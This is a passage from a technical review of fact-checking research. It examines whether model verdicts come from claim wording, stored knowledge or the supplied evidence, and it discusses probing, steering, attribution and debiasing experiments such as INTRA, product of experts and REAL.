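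Lou and colleagues measured how much the presence of a passage affects a model's hidden states, whatever the passage says. They compared questions such as "What is the capital of France?" with the same questions after a passage that contradicts the model's stored answer, for example by naming Lyon. They used the difference between the average hidden states as a direction from the passage towards the stored answer. They then repeated the calculation with passages that agreed with the stored answer and with irrelevant passages. The directions were similar, with cosines between 0.875 and 0.899. Much of the difference between prompts with and without a passage therefore has little to do with whether the passage contradicts the stored answer. Deng and colleagues' measure uses the same kind of difference.

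Three controls would help distinguish the possible reasons a verifier's internal state moves when evidence is removed. An experimenter could write claims and documents about invented people, scramble the words of real claims, or keep the evidence and delete an equal length of irrelevant text instead. The table shows how far the state should move towards the claim-only state under each control, compared with ordinary evidence removal.

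| Control | If stored facts cause the movement | If the claim's wording causes it | If the shorter prompt causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people and places | Much less | As much | As much |
| Scrambled claims | Less | Much less | As much |
| Irrelevant text deleted | Hardly at all | Hardly at all | As much |

Each control has a weakness. Invented names are unfamiliar to the model, and a scrambled claim still contains names that may activate stored facts. Deleting irrelevant text may also increase the influence of stored facts. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which six language models were given a passage before a question. In over 60 per cent of cases, they did not give an answer they had learned in training, whether or not the passage was relevant. A passage about medieval poetry, for example, might stop a model from naming the director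 of *The Dark Knight*. If so, deleting any text could partly restore such answers.

Replacing the deleted evidence with irrelevant text of the same length avoids this problem too. The claim-only prompt should also keep the instruction to rely strictly on the evidence, so that the two prompts differ only in the document.

### Reading truth from hidden states

A model's hidden states can contain information about whether a claim is true even when the model's verdict does not. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) introduces INTRA, a method for extracting this information without supplying any evidence. INTRA presents the claim as the model's own reply to the instruction "Generate true statement" and records the hidden states, without retraining the model itself.

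INTRA first combines the hidden states of all the claim's tokens into one average per layer, with learned weights that give some tokens more influence than others. A simple classifier then turns each average into a probability that the claim is true:

pₗ = σ(w · hₗ)

Here hₗ is the weighted average for layer l, w is a list of learned weights, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. INTRA then puts the probabilities from different layers on a common scale and adds them up, again with learned weights. It uses only the middle third of the layers (layers 11 to 22 in Llama 3.1 8B).

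Vazhentsev and colleagues trained INTRA on one dataset, AC-PopQA, and tested it on held-out claims from that dataset and on eight other datasets. The claims in AC-PopQA are Llama's answers to questions about subjects of varying popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. The training and test parts share no subjects or question templates. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B as ROC-AUC, the probability (in per cent) that a method rates a random false claim as more doubtful than a random true one. Guessing scores 50. "Prompted" means that Llama explained its reasoning briefly and then answered true or false. "Text probability" is the probability Llama assigns to the claim's exact sequence of words.

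| Dataset | Origin of the claims | INTRA | Prompted | Text probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-PopQA | Llama's short answers | 89.3 | 72.8 | 78.2 |
| AC-WH | Llama's long answers about rare subjects | 73.5 | 73.8 | 70.0 |
| UHead | Mistral's long answers about popular subjects | 66.4 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| Common Claims | GPT-3 | 75.0 | 74.3 | 65.0 |
| AVeriTeC | Public statements | 66.7 | 62.9 | 67.4 |
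| X-Fact | Public statements in 25 languages | 57.1 | 51.9 | 53.5 |
| Cities | Templates | 99.0 | 98.6 | 95.8 |
| Companies | Templates | 93.0 | 89.5 | 74.9 |
| CounterFact | Templates | 79.1 | 75.4 | 70.1 |
| Average | | 77.7 | 74.7 | 71.6 |

INTRA averaged 77.7, the same as a Llama prompted with web search results. It averaged 72.8 with Ministral 8B and 69.5 with Phi-4-mini, two other small models. GPT-4.1, a much larger model from OpenAI, scored 84.0 when prompted without evidence.

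Most of INTRA's lead over the prompted model comes from AC-PopQA, the dataset INTRA was trained on. On the other eight datasets, INTRA averages 76.2 and the prompted model 74.9. Vazhentsev and colleagues suspect that the three template datasets are contaminated, because researchers have used them so often to design such methods. When those three are also excluded, the averages are 67.7 and 67.1. Llama's hidden states thus provide little more information about whether these claims are true than prompting Llama does.

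INTRA did best in all five popularity groups of AC-PopQA, including the rarest subjects. When Llama has no stored facts about a person, its answer is a guess and usually wrong, so INTRA may have learned to detect unfamiliar subjects instead of false statements. Its result on rare subjects therefore may not show that the model stores many obscure facts. A verifier could also use a subject's unfamiliarity as a signal to abstain.

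INTRA is also a claim-only classifier. The habits of one group of annotators cannot explain its results on the other datasets, but it could have learned what plausible statements look like in general. The results on AVeriTeC suggest this. Text probability, which needs no labels, did slightly better there than INTRA with Llama, and much better with the other two models (65.0 against 56.2 for Ministral, and 64.0 against 55.8 for Phi-4-mini). There is no clear sign that INTRA detects more than plausibility, at least for real-world claims.

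Deng and colleagues looked for signs of stored knowledge at the end of the network, but Vazhentsev and colleagues found that information about truth was easier to read from the middle layers. When they trained INTRA on only the last layers, its average fell from 77.7 to 68.0.

### Information that is present but unused

A classifier's success on hidden states, like a high claim-only score, shows that information is available, but not that the model's verdict depends on it. Given the Pink Floyd claim without the founding date, a model might answer NEI while a classifier correctly reads "false" from its hidden state. Another model might answer refuted because of the claim's wording, even though the stored year is just as readable.

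The reading can also change with the surrounding text. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested classifiers of this kind on sentences that followed supporting or contradicting ones. The classifiers responded to the context, often even when it should not have affected the sentence's truth. INTRA's score on a prompt with partial evidence could therefore reflect both the model's stored facts and the remaining text.

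To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and observe the answer. Schouten and colleagues moved the representation of a premise along a direction associated with truth and examined the effect on the hypothesis. Their results suggest that such directions causally affect how a model draws inferences from context.

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, compared two prompts that made the same false claim with different authority. One prompt stated that the grass is definitely purple, while the other called it an unverified rumour. The models followed the context far more often when it sounded authoritative. Shih and colleagues used other prompts, in which context and memory agreed, to estimate a direction for authority in the models' activations. They then swapped only the values along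 this direction between the two original prompts.

After the swaps, the difference between the two prompts shrank by 68 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B, 56 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and 30 per cent in OLMo 2 7B. Swaps along random directions had almost no effect. These percentages sum the changes from both swaps, so a full exchange of behaviour would be 200 per cent. On average, a single swap produced 34, 28 and 15 per cent of the difference. The models therefore used the authority direction, but it accounted for only part of their choice.

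In a further experiment, Shih and colleagues applied authority directions learned from facts about states to facts about countries, and vice versa. The directions separated high from low authority almost perfectly, with ROC-AUC values of at least 99.5 per cent. Authority changed how often the model followed the context by 45 and 49 percentage points, but the strongest intervention with these directions at any one layer changed it by only 1.4 and 3.8 points. The two results are not directly comparable with the main experiment, which intervened at eight layers in succession and so had a larger effect. Still, anyone who saw only the classifier's scores would have greatly overestimated the directions' influence.

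Interventions can also mislead, because changing more of the hidden state can alter more answers without isolating the information the researchers had in mind. When Shih and colleagues added a second direction at each of the eight layers, the average effect of a swap in Qwen2.5 7B rose from 33 to 69 per cent of the difference. But directions estimated from randomly shuffled authority labels had at least as large an effect in all 99 trials.

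### Steering towards memory or context

Lou and colleagues steered answers by adding a multiple of their direction to the hidden state at a single layer, or subtracting it, while the model read a passage that contradicted a well-known fact. On the NQ-Swap question set, adding it raised the share of stored answers from 33 to 81 per cent for Gemma 2 9B, but only from 47 to 55 per cent for Qwen3 8B. Subtracting it made both models follow the passage more often.

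The directions from irrelevant passages also worked. On another dataset, ParaConflict, Llama gave its stored answer in 16 per cent of cases without steering, 74 per cent with the irrelevant-passage direction and 87 per cent with the contradictory-passage direction. Across four datasets, the irrelevant-passage direction produced between 48 and 82 per cent of the gain from the contradictory-passage direction. This partly supports Deng and colleagues by showing that pushing a hidden state towards that of a prompt without text can make a model answer from memory. But a question such as "What is the capital of France?" contains no wording that suggests an answer. When a model checks a claim, the same push might instead strengthen the influence of the claim's wording.

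The success of such interventions also varies with the material. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) steered models between stored knowledge and context in code generation. The results depended on the task and the direction of steering. Steering towards the context seemed easier for knowledge that had probably appeared less often in pre-training. To examine conflicts between facts stored in the same model, *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) copied activations from one run to another. For Meta's OPT-2.7B, the best success rate fell from 66.5 per cent on artificial conflicts to 30.3 per cent on real ones.

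None of these experiments intervened on a verdict after the decisive evidence had been removed. A test could use two versions of the Pink Floyd claim, one with 1967 and one with 1965, and omit the founding date from the evidence. If the model calls the first refuted and the second supported, the experimenter could swap the two claims' values along a direction associated with truth. A verdict that rests on the stored year should then change. Random directions of the same size would serve as the control, as they did for Shih and colleagues.

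### The weight of the claim against the evidence

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributes to a model's output. Some of these methods need access to activations, but LIME and SHAP only vary the input and observe how the output changes. Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, applied LIME and SHAP to whole pieces of evidence rather than single words. They kept the claim fixed, gave the verifier many different subsets of the evidence, and fitted a simple sum to its predictions:

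Prediction ≈ contributions of the evidence pieces + intercept

The intercept is the part of the prediction that no piece of evidence explains. Bussotti and colleagues call it the claim/baseline component and warn against treating it as the causal effect of the claim, because it can also include a preference for one verdict. Only the intercept remains when there is no evidence, so the intercept is as ambiguous as any verdict on a claim alone.

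On the two-label version of FEVEROUS, a fine-tuned RoBERTa's refuted verdicts depended mostly on useful evidence, while for its supported verdicts only the intercept was clearly different from zero. Bussotti and colleagues suggest that the model may accept a claim whenever it finds nothing to refute it. If so, deleting the evidence for a true claim would leave the verdict unchanged, even if the model had stored no relevant fact and the claim contained no telltale phrase. On AVeriTeC, the intercept dominated for every verdict, both for RoBERTa and GFCE, a smaller fine-tuned system that also selects evidence as an explanation.

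Llama 3.1 70B, which was not trained on these datasets, seemed to rely more on evidence than the other models did. Bussotti and colleagues treat its results as a rough indication because they tested only 100 subsets per claim for this model, compared with 500 for the others.

A small intercept does not rule out stored knowledge, either. SHAP considers every order in which the pieces of evidence could be added and averages the change that each piece causes. Suppose a model needs both sentences to refute the Pink Floyd claim, the one that identifies the band and the one that gives the year. Each sentence then receives half the credit, and the intercept is zero. Another model that has stored the year but not the album's artist needs only the sentence that identifies the band. That sentence receives all the credit, even though the verdict also depends on the stored year, and the intercept is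 still zero.

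## What changes in training reveal

Researchers have proposed several ways to train models to use the evidence more, and each also tests what caused the problem. If a developer breaks the link between wording and verdict in the training data, and the model then follows the evidence more often, claim-only patterns must have influenced the original model's verdicts. This inference holds only if the change removes the suspected cause and no other, and if the new training doesn't simply teach the behaviour that the test rewards.

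### Balancing the phrases

Schuster and colleagues tried to remove the influence of telltale phrases by re-weighting the training claims. Each claim i counts 1 + αᵢ times in training, where αᵢ is a positive number. For a phrase w and a verdict c, they define the bias as a weighted share:

Bias(w, c) = weight of the claims with phrase w and verdict c / weight of all claims with phrase w

For each phrase, the method finds the verdict with the largest bias. It then sets the weights to minimize the sum of these biases, with a penalty for extreme weights. Because this happens before training, the method works with any model.

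Before re-weighting, 83 per cent of the occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims. Re-weighting reduced the weighted share to 35 per cent, close to the one-third at which the phrase would be uninformative. If 100 claims contain the phrase and the 83 refuted ones keep a weight of 1, the other 17 need an average weight of about 9 to reach that share, because 83 / (83 + 17 × 9.1) is roughly 0.35.

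The table shows accuracy in per cent on FEVER's supported and refuted development claims and on the rewritten pairs of the symmetric test set.

| Model | FEVER, ordinary training | FEVER, re-weighted | Rewritten pairs, ordinary training | Rewritten pairs, re-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 84.6 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| ESIM | 80.8 | 76.0 | 55.9 | 59.3 |

Both models improved on the rewritten pairs, so the phrases had contributed to their errors. But BERT gained only 3.3 points, or about 24 of 717 pairs, even though the ten strongest phrases for refuted claims had lost nearly all their information, so most of the errors must have another source.

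Stored facts are unlikely to explain the errors ESIM still made after re-weighting. It got about 41 per cent of the rewritten pairs wrong, even though it started from GloVe word vectors, which contain far less knowledge than BERT. Better explanations are patterns that the weights did not balance, or difficulty in comparing two sentences.

The lower accuracy on FEVER would be expected if the models had lost a useful shortcut, since the development claims contain the same phrases as the training claims. Large weights may also have lowered accuracy by making the models depend heavily on a few unusual examples.

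### A product of experts

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, let a second model find the patterns. This model, the claim-only expert, predicts the verdict from the claim, while the main model receives both claim and evidence. During training, the method multiplies their probabilities for each verdict and rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

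p(y) = b(y) · m(y) / Σₖ b(k) · m(k)

Here b(y) is the expert's probability for verdict y, m(y) is the main model's, and the sum runs over all verdicts. The main model learns from the error of the combined prediction p. After training, the developer discards the expert and uses the main model alone.

For example, suppose there are two possible verdicts and the main model gives each a probability of 0.5, while the expert has learned to predict "refuted" when a claim contains "did not". Training raises the main model's score for the correct verdict in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the combined prediction gives to that verdict.

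| Training claim | Expert's probability for the correct verdict | Combined probability | Correction to the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "did not", refuted | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| No telltale phrase | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Contains "did not", supported | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Without the expert, the correction would be 0.5 each time. With it, the main model learns little from claims whose wording points to the correct verdict, and a lot from claims whose wording is misleading. In the last row, the main model has to give "supported" a probability above 0.9 before the combined prediction favours the correct verdict, which it can do reliably only by using the evidence.

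With this method, BERT's accuracy on the symmetric test set rose from 56.49 to 66.25 per cent, or from 405 to 475 of the 717 new pairs. Its accuracy on FEVER's development set also rose slightly, from 85.99 to 86.46 per cent.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tested a simpler method, debiased focal loss, which multiplies the main model's error on each example by (1 − b)², where b is the probability the expert assigns to the correct verdict. In the example above, the error on the refuted claim with "did not" would be multiplied by 0.01 and the error on the supported one by 0.81. Trained this way, BERT scored 64.02 per cent on the symmetric set, but its accuracy on FEVER fell to 83.07 per cent.

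That fall illustrates an objection that Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, raise against methods that discount easy examples. A claim with a telltale phrase can still come with useful evidence, so a model that barely trains on it learns less about reading evidence. They propose keeping every example but making the model less certain about those that an expert can solve. An ordinary model, the teacher, first assigns probabilities to the verdicts. The method raises each probability to the power 1 − b and rescales the results, and a new model learns to reproduce them. If the teacher gives the correct one of two verdicts a probability of 95 per cent, the new target is about 57 per cent when b is 0.9 and about 93 per cent when b is 0.1.

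Utama and colleagues report that this improves results on test sets without the usual shortcuts while preserving accuracy on ordinary ones. A drop on FEVER after debiasing is therefore a poor measure of how much a model relied on wording, because some of the drop may come from lost training on the evidence.

### What a claim-only expert learns

The expert may have captured more than wording, which would weaken the gain of almost ten points as evidence for the wording explanation. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues describe the expert as a simple model on top of the main one. Its first layer has 768 units, the same width as BERT's hidden state, so it seems to take BERT's representation of the claim as input. They stop the expert's errors from changing any part it shares with the main model, but facts that BERT stored in pre-training could still reach the expert.

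If BERT has stored the fact that Tim Roth is English, its representation of "Tim Roth is an American actor" may contain a sign that the claim is false, which the expert can learn to use. The product of experts would then discount this claim just as it discounts a refuted claim containing "did not". Training would reward the main model less for relying on stored facts as well as on wording. Either change could account for some of the 70 additional correct answers.

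Re-weighting does not have this ambiguity, because it only counts phrases. It gained 3.3 points, compared with 9.8 for the product of experts, but the difference does not measure the influence of knowledge. The product of experts might have gained more because it also suppressed stored facts, because an expert can recognise longer patterns than a phrase count can, or because the two methods adjust training in different ways.

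A better comparison would use the product of experts twice, once with an expert that starts from BERT and once with one that starts from random word vectors. The InferSent classifier with random vectors correctly predicted 54.1 per cent of FEVER's verdicts from claims alone, so the second expert could learn a lot from wording while having almost no stored facts. If it produced most of the gain that the BERT expert does, wording would be the main cause of that gain.

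*Learning from others' mistakes* describes an expert, TinyBERT, that probably stores few facts, in this case because it is small, with 4 million parameters compared with 110 million for the main BERT model. TinyBERT receives both sentences of an inference example, and the method doesn't specify which shortcut it should learn. Among 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high certainty, 43 per cent were false contradictions with a negation in the hypothesis, and 43 per cent were false entailments with many shared words. A product of experts with TinyBERT would therefore discourage reliance on word overlap as well as on negation, so any gain would be harder to attribute to the wording of the claim alone.

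### Closed-world pre-training

Pratapa and colleagues tried to suppress stored knowledge instead. Before training BERT on FEVER as usual, they gave it extra training on a made-up world in which only the supplied text counts and nothing it had read about real people helps. The text consists of facts such as "Bob is blue" and rules such as "Blue people are white", from which a model can conclude that Bob is white.

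This training had two versions. In the closed-world version, statements that the text neither proves nor disproves, such as "Fiona is red", have the verdict NEI. The skipped-fact version removes a fact required for the proof. For example, "Fiona is kind" is supported while the text contains that sentence and becomes NEI without it. BERT learned both tasks well, with 92.5 per cent accuracy on the closed-world test set and 91.4 per cent on the skipped-fact test set.

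The next table shows what happened on FEVER, in per cent. Transformer-XH and KGAT also use BERT to represent the sentences.

| Test set | Model | No extra training | Closed-world | Skipped-fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | BERT | 77.3 | 74.8 | 74.3 |
| FEVER | Transformer-XH | 76.7 | 74.6 | 74.5 |
| FEVER | KGAT | 77.5 | 73.8 | 73.6 |
| Symmetric | BERT | 57.5 | 51.6 | 55.1 |
| Symmetric | Transformer-XH | 55.4 | 51.0 | 59.0 |
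| Symmetric | KGAT | 28.0 | 17.1 | 14.4 |
| FEVER, names masked | BERT | 73.2 | 68.0 | 70.9 |
| FEVER, names masked | Transformer-XH | 70.4 | 68.1 | 65.8 |
| FEVER, names masked | KGAT | 74.3 | 70.8 | 69.1 |

The extra training lowered accuracy in 17 of 18 comparisons. The exception was Transformer-XH, which gained 3.6 points on the symmetric set after the skipped-fact training. Pratapa and colleagues conclude that world knowledge helps on FEVER.

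The masked results do not support the conclusion that the models lost accuracy because they could no longer use stored facts. If that were the cause, the loss should have been smaller when the names were hidden, since the models already could not use most of those facts. The loss was larger in four of six comparisons. When the team trained BERT on masked text, the extra training still lowered its accuracy by 1.9 and 2.1 points, compared with 2.5 and 3.0 on ordinary FEVER. Lost knowledge could account for the difference of less than a point, but not for most of the drop in accuracy.

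A more likely cause is the artificial text, which Pratapa and colleagues acknowledge differs greatly from FEVER's. Training on sentences about blue and kind people may have made BERT worse at processing ordinary prose. The later training on FEVER may also have reversed any learned tendency to ignore stored facts. Because Pratapa and colleagues did not test the models on claims without evidence before and after the extra training, the experiment does not show whether it reduced reliance on stored knowledge.

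They considered making a skipped-fact version of FEVER itself, but its gold evidence is not precise enough. One evidence set for the claim "Roman Atwood is a content creator" contains a sentence that calls him a YouTube personality and another about the meaning of "comedian". Deleting the second sentence leaves the claim supported, so labelling the result NEI would train the model on a wrong label.

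### Training on shortened evidence

Atanasova and colleagues dealt with this problem by using other models to check the deletions. To train BERT, for example, they shortened the evidence for a claim and kept the result as an NEI example only if RoBERTa and ALBERT both predicted NEI. They also took the sentence from the same document that shared the most words with the claim. They added this distractor to the full evidence to make a new example with the original verdict, and used it alone as another NEI example.

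They used these examples in two ways. Data augmentation simply adds them to the training set with their labels. Contrastive learning instead compares the model's internal representations. It pulls the original example, e, towards the version with the added distractor, e⁺, and pushes it away from the versions with insufficient evidence, eₖ⁻:

Contrastive loss = −log σ(s(e, e⁺)) − Σₖ log σ(1 − s(e, eₖ⁻))

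Here s is the cosine of the angle between two representations, minus a constant, and σ again gives a value between 0 and 1. The published formula lacks the minus signs, so minimising the loss as printed would do the opposite of what the text describes. Training minimises the sum of this loss and the ordinary error on the verdicts.

Augmentation raised macro F1 on SufficientFacts, a test set of shortened evidence, by 5.6 to 16.8 points, and contrastive learning raised it by 1.6 to 16.8 points, depending on the model and dataset. The augmented models also improved slightly on all the ordinary test sets, so they had not just become more reluctant to decide.

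After either kind of training, the models gave verdicts on fewer than 1 per cent of the SufficientFacts claims when they received no evidence, compared with up to 36 per cent before. Atanasova and colleagues infer that the new training reduced claim-only bias. But it discourages verdicts based on wording and verdicts based on memory equally, because the training examples pair claims with too little evidence and are labelled NEI (not enough information), without correcting for any particular phrase or fact.

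One case helps narrow down the cause. The claim is that Jean-Jacques Dessalines was born on 2 October 2017, and the only remaining evidence is that he defeated a French army at the Battle of Vertières. RoBERTa classified the claim as supported. A stored fact about Dessalines, who led the Haitian Revolution, would have produced the opposite verdict. Augmentation corrected the verdict to NEI, but contrastive learning did not.

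Some of the improvement probably came from the models relying less on word overlap. Among claims they labelled NEI, average overlap with the evidence rose from 61 to 68 per cent on HoVer after the new training, and from 63 to 65 per cent on FEVER. So the models had become more likely to answer NEI even when the text resembled the claim. The distractors were meant to teach this, but the training always combined them with shortened evidence, so their separate effect is unknown.

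Another limitation is that the method accepts a shortened text only if two other models classify it as insufficient, so cases that all three models get wrong never become NEI examples. Those cases are the most interesting for finding the cause, and their absence may be one reason the augmented models still scored only 67 to 70 per cent on the FEVER part of SufficientFacts.

### REAL

Deng and colleagues applied the same idea to large language models in a method called REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning). Each FEVER claim appears twice in training, once with the full document and once without its gold evidence. The model has to return the original verdict with its evidence in the first case, and NEI with no evidence in the second:

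Loss = −log P(verdict, evidence | claim, document) − log P(NEI, no evidence | claim, shortened document)

To avoid leaving unmarked evidence in the shortened documents, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5 32B to mark every relevant sentence. They then added to the gold evidence every sentence that at least two of the models had marked.

REAL raised Llama 3.1 8B's immediate sensitivity, the share of its accuracy that disappears after the first deletion, from 43.79 to 99.06 per cent on FEVER. Its accuracy with the full text also rose, from 83.08 to 95.66 per cent. Llama was trained only on FEVER, but its sensitivity was at least 92 per cent on SciFact, ClimateFEVER and Check-COVID. Qwen2.5 7B's sensitivity on FEVER rose similarly, from 59.95 to 99.04 per cent.

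Deng and colleagues credit REAL with restraining parametric knowledge. But the second half of its loss penalises any verdict on a shortened document, whatever the reason for it, so REAL's success does not show that parametric knowledge caused those verdicts. For example, the loss would give the same correction to three models that keep labelling "Queen is a British rock band formed in London" as supported, even though one might do so because it has stored where the band formed, another because the claim resembles FEVER's supported claims, and a third because it never learned to abstain.

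The training probably also leaves the stored facts in place, because it changes only a small set of added weights and a model can learn to withhold a fact without losing it. These results don't show how the model treats evidence that was never sufficient, because Deng and colleagues excluded all claims originally labelled NEI from training and testing.

### The model that never saw NEI

Removing the NEI claims had a large effect on one of their comparison models, another copy of Llama that they fine-tuned on the same FEVER claims in the usual way, with the evidence always intact. Every training example therefore had the verdict supported or refuted. The table shows accuracy against the original verdicts, in per cent, calculated from the published measures. After four deletions, a model that abstains correctly should score near zero.

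| Dataset | Untuned, full text | Untuned, after four | Intact evidence only, full text | Intact evidence only, after four | REAL, full text | REAL, after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 83 | 27 | 96 | 86 | 96 | 0 |
| SciFact | 83 | 6 | 90 | 76 | 89 | 0 |
| ClimateFEVER | 69 | 19 | 84 | 78 | 75 | 0 |
| Check-COVID | 83 | 6 | 88 | 72 | 89 | 0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made Llama much less dependent on the evidence. On FEVER, the fine-tuned model was still about 86 per cent accurate after four deletions, compared with 27 per cent for the untuned model. Deng and colleagues again point to parametric knowledge, but both models had the same pre-training, so any difference in what they knew must have come from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on FEVER could add few facts about the test claims, because FEVER does not split claims from one Wikipedia page between the training and test sets. It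 could add even fewer about the scientific findings in SciFact, where fine-tuning raised accuracy after deletion from 6 to 76 per cent.

Fine-tuning clearly changed which verdicts the model gave. The untuned model often answered NEI. The fine-tuned one had seen thousands of examples in which NEI was never correct, so it probably stopped using that answer. This explains why it kept giving definite verdicts, but not why they were so often right, since guessing between two equally common verdicts would score 50 per cent.

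The wording of FEVER's claims could account for much of the rest. Thorne and Vlachos's claim-only classifier, trained on the same two verdicts, scored 79.09 per cent without evidence. Llama is a far larger model and may have learned the wording patterns better, which could close the remaining gap of about seven points. Stored facts could also contribute. The untuned model may have stored many of the relevant facts but abstained because its prompt required it to rely on the evidence. Once it no longer abstained, those facts could influence its verdicts even if training added no new knowledge.

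Accuracy after deletion was only about ten points lower on SciFact than on FEVER, although patterns in FEVER's wording should be less useful for claims about cells and drugs than for claims about actors and films. Negation patterns may transfer, since people also wrote SciFact's negations by hand. The mix of verdicts may also matter, because a model that always gives the same verdict instead of abstaining is right on every claim with that verdict. On ClimateFEVER, about 72 per cent of the supported and refuted claims appear to have the same label. Always choosing that label would score only six points less than the fine-tuned model did after four deletions.

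Leftover evidence is a more serious concern on SciFact. The procedure deletes the sentences the model cites, and this model cited only 43 per cent of the gold evidence before the first deletion, so much of the decisive text may have survived. Deng and colleagues also trained a version on the more complete evidence marked by the three language models, still without any deletions. It cited 75 per cent of the gold evidence and found at least one gold sentence for 95 per cent of the claims it classified correctly. Its accuracy was still about 72 per cent after four deletions, so poor citation explains little of why accuracy persists.

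The encoders that Atanasova and colleagues trained on FEVER had access to the same telltale phrases, but their training data included NEI claims, and they almost always abstained when they received no evidence. Although the models and tests differ too much for an exact comparison, this suggests that learning from FEVER's wording does not by itself make a model give a verdict without evidence. Losing the option to abstain seems to matter more for whether a model gives a verdict, while wording, stored facts or a bias toward one verdict can then determine which one it gives.

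An experimenter could test this by fine-tuning a third copy of Llama on intact evidence and FEVER's ordinary NEI claims, with no deletions. If that copy abstained when the evidence was removed, the loss of abstention would be the main reason for the 86 per cent. If it still gave the same verdicts as before, the experimenter could replace the names in its training and test claims, or balance the phrases as Schuster and colleagues did, to see which change stopped those verdicts.
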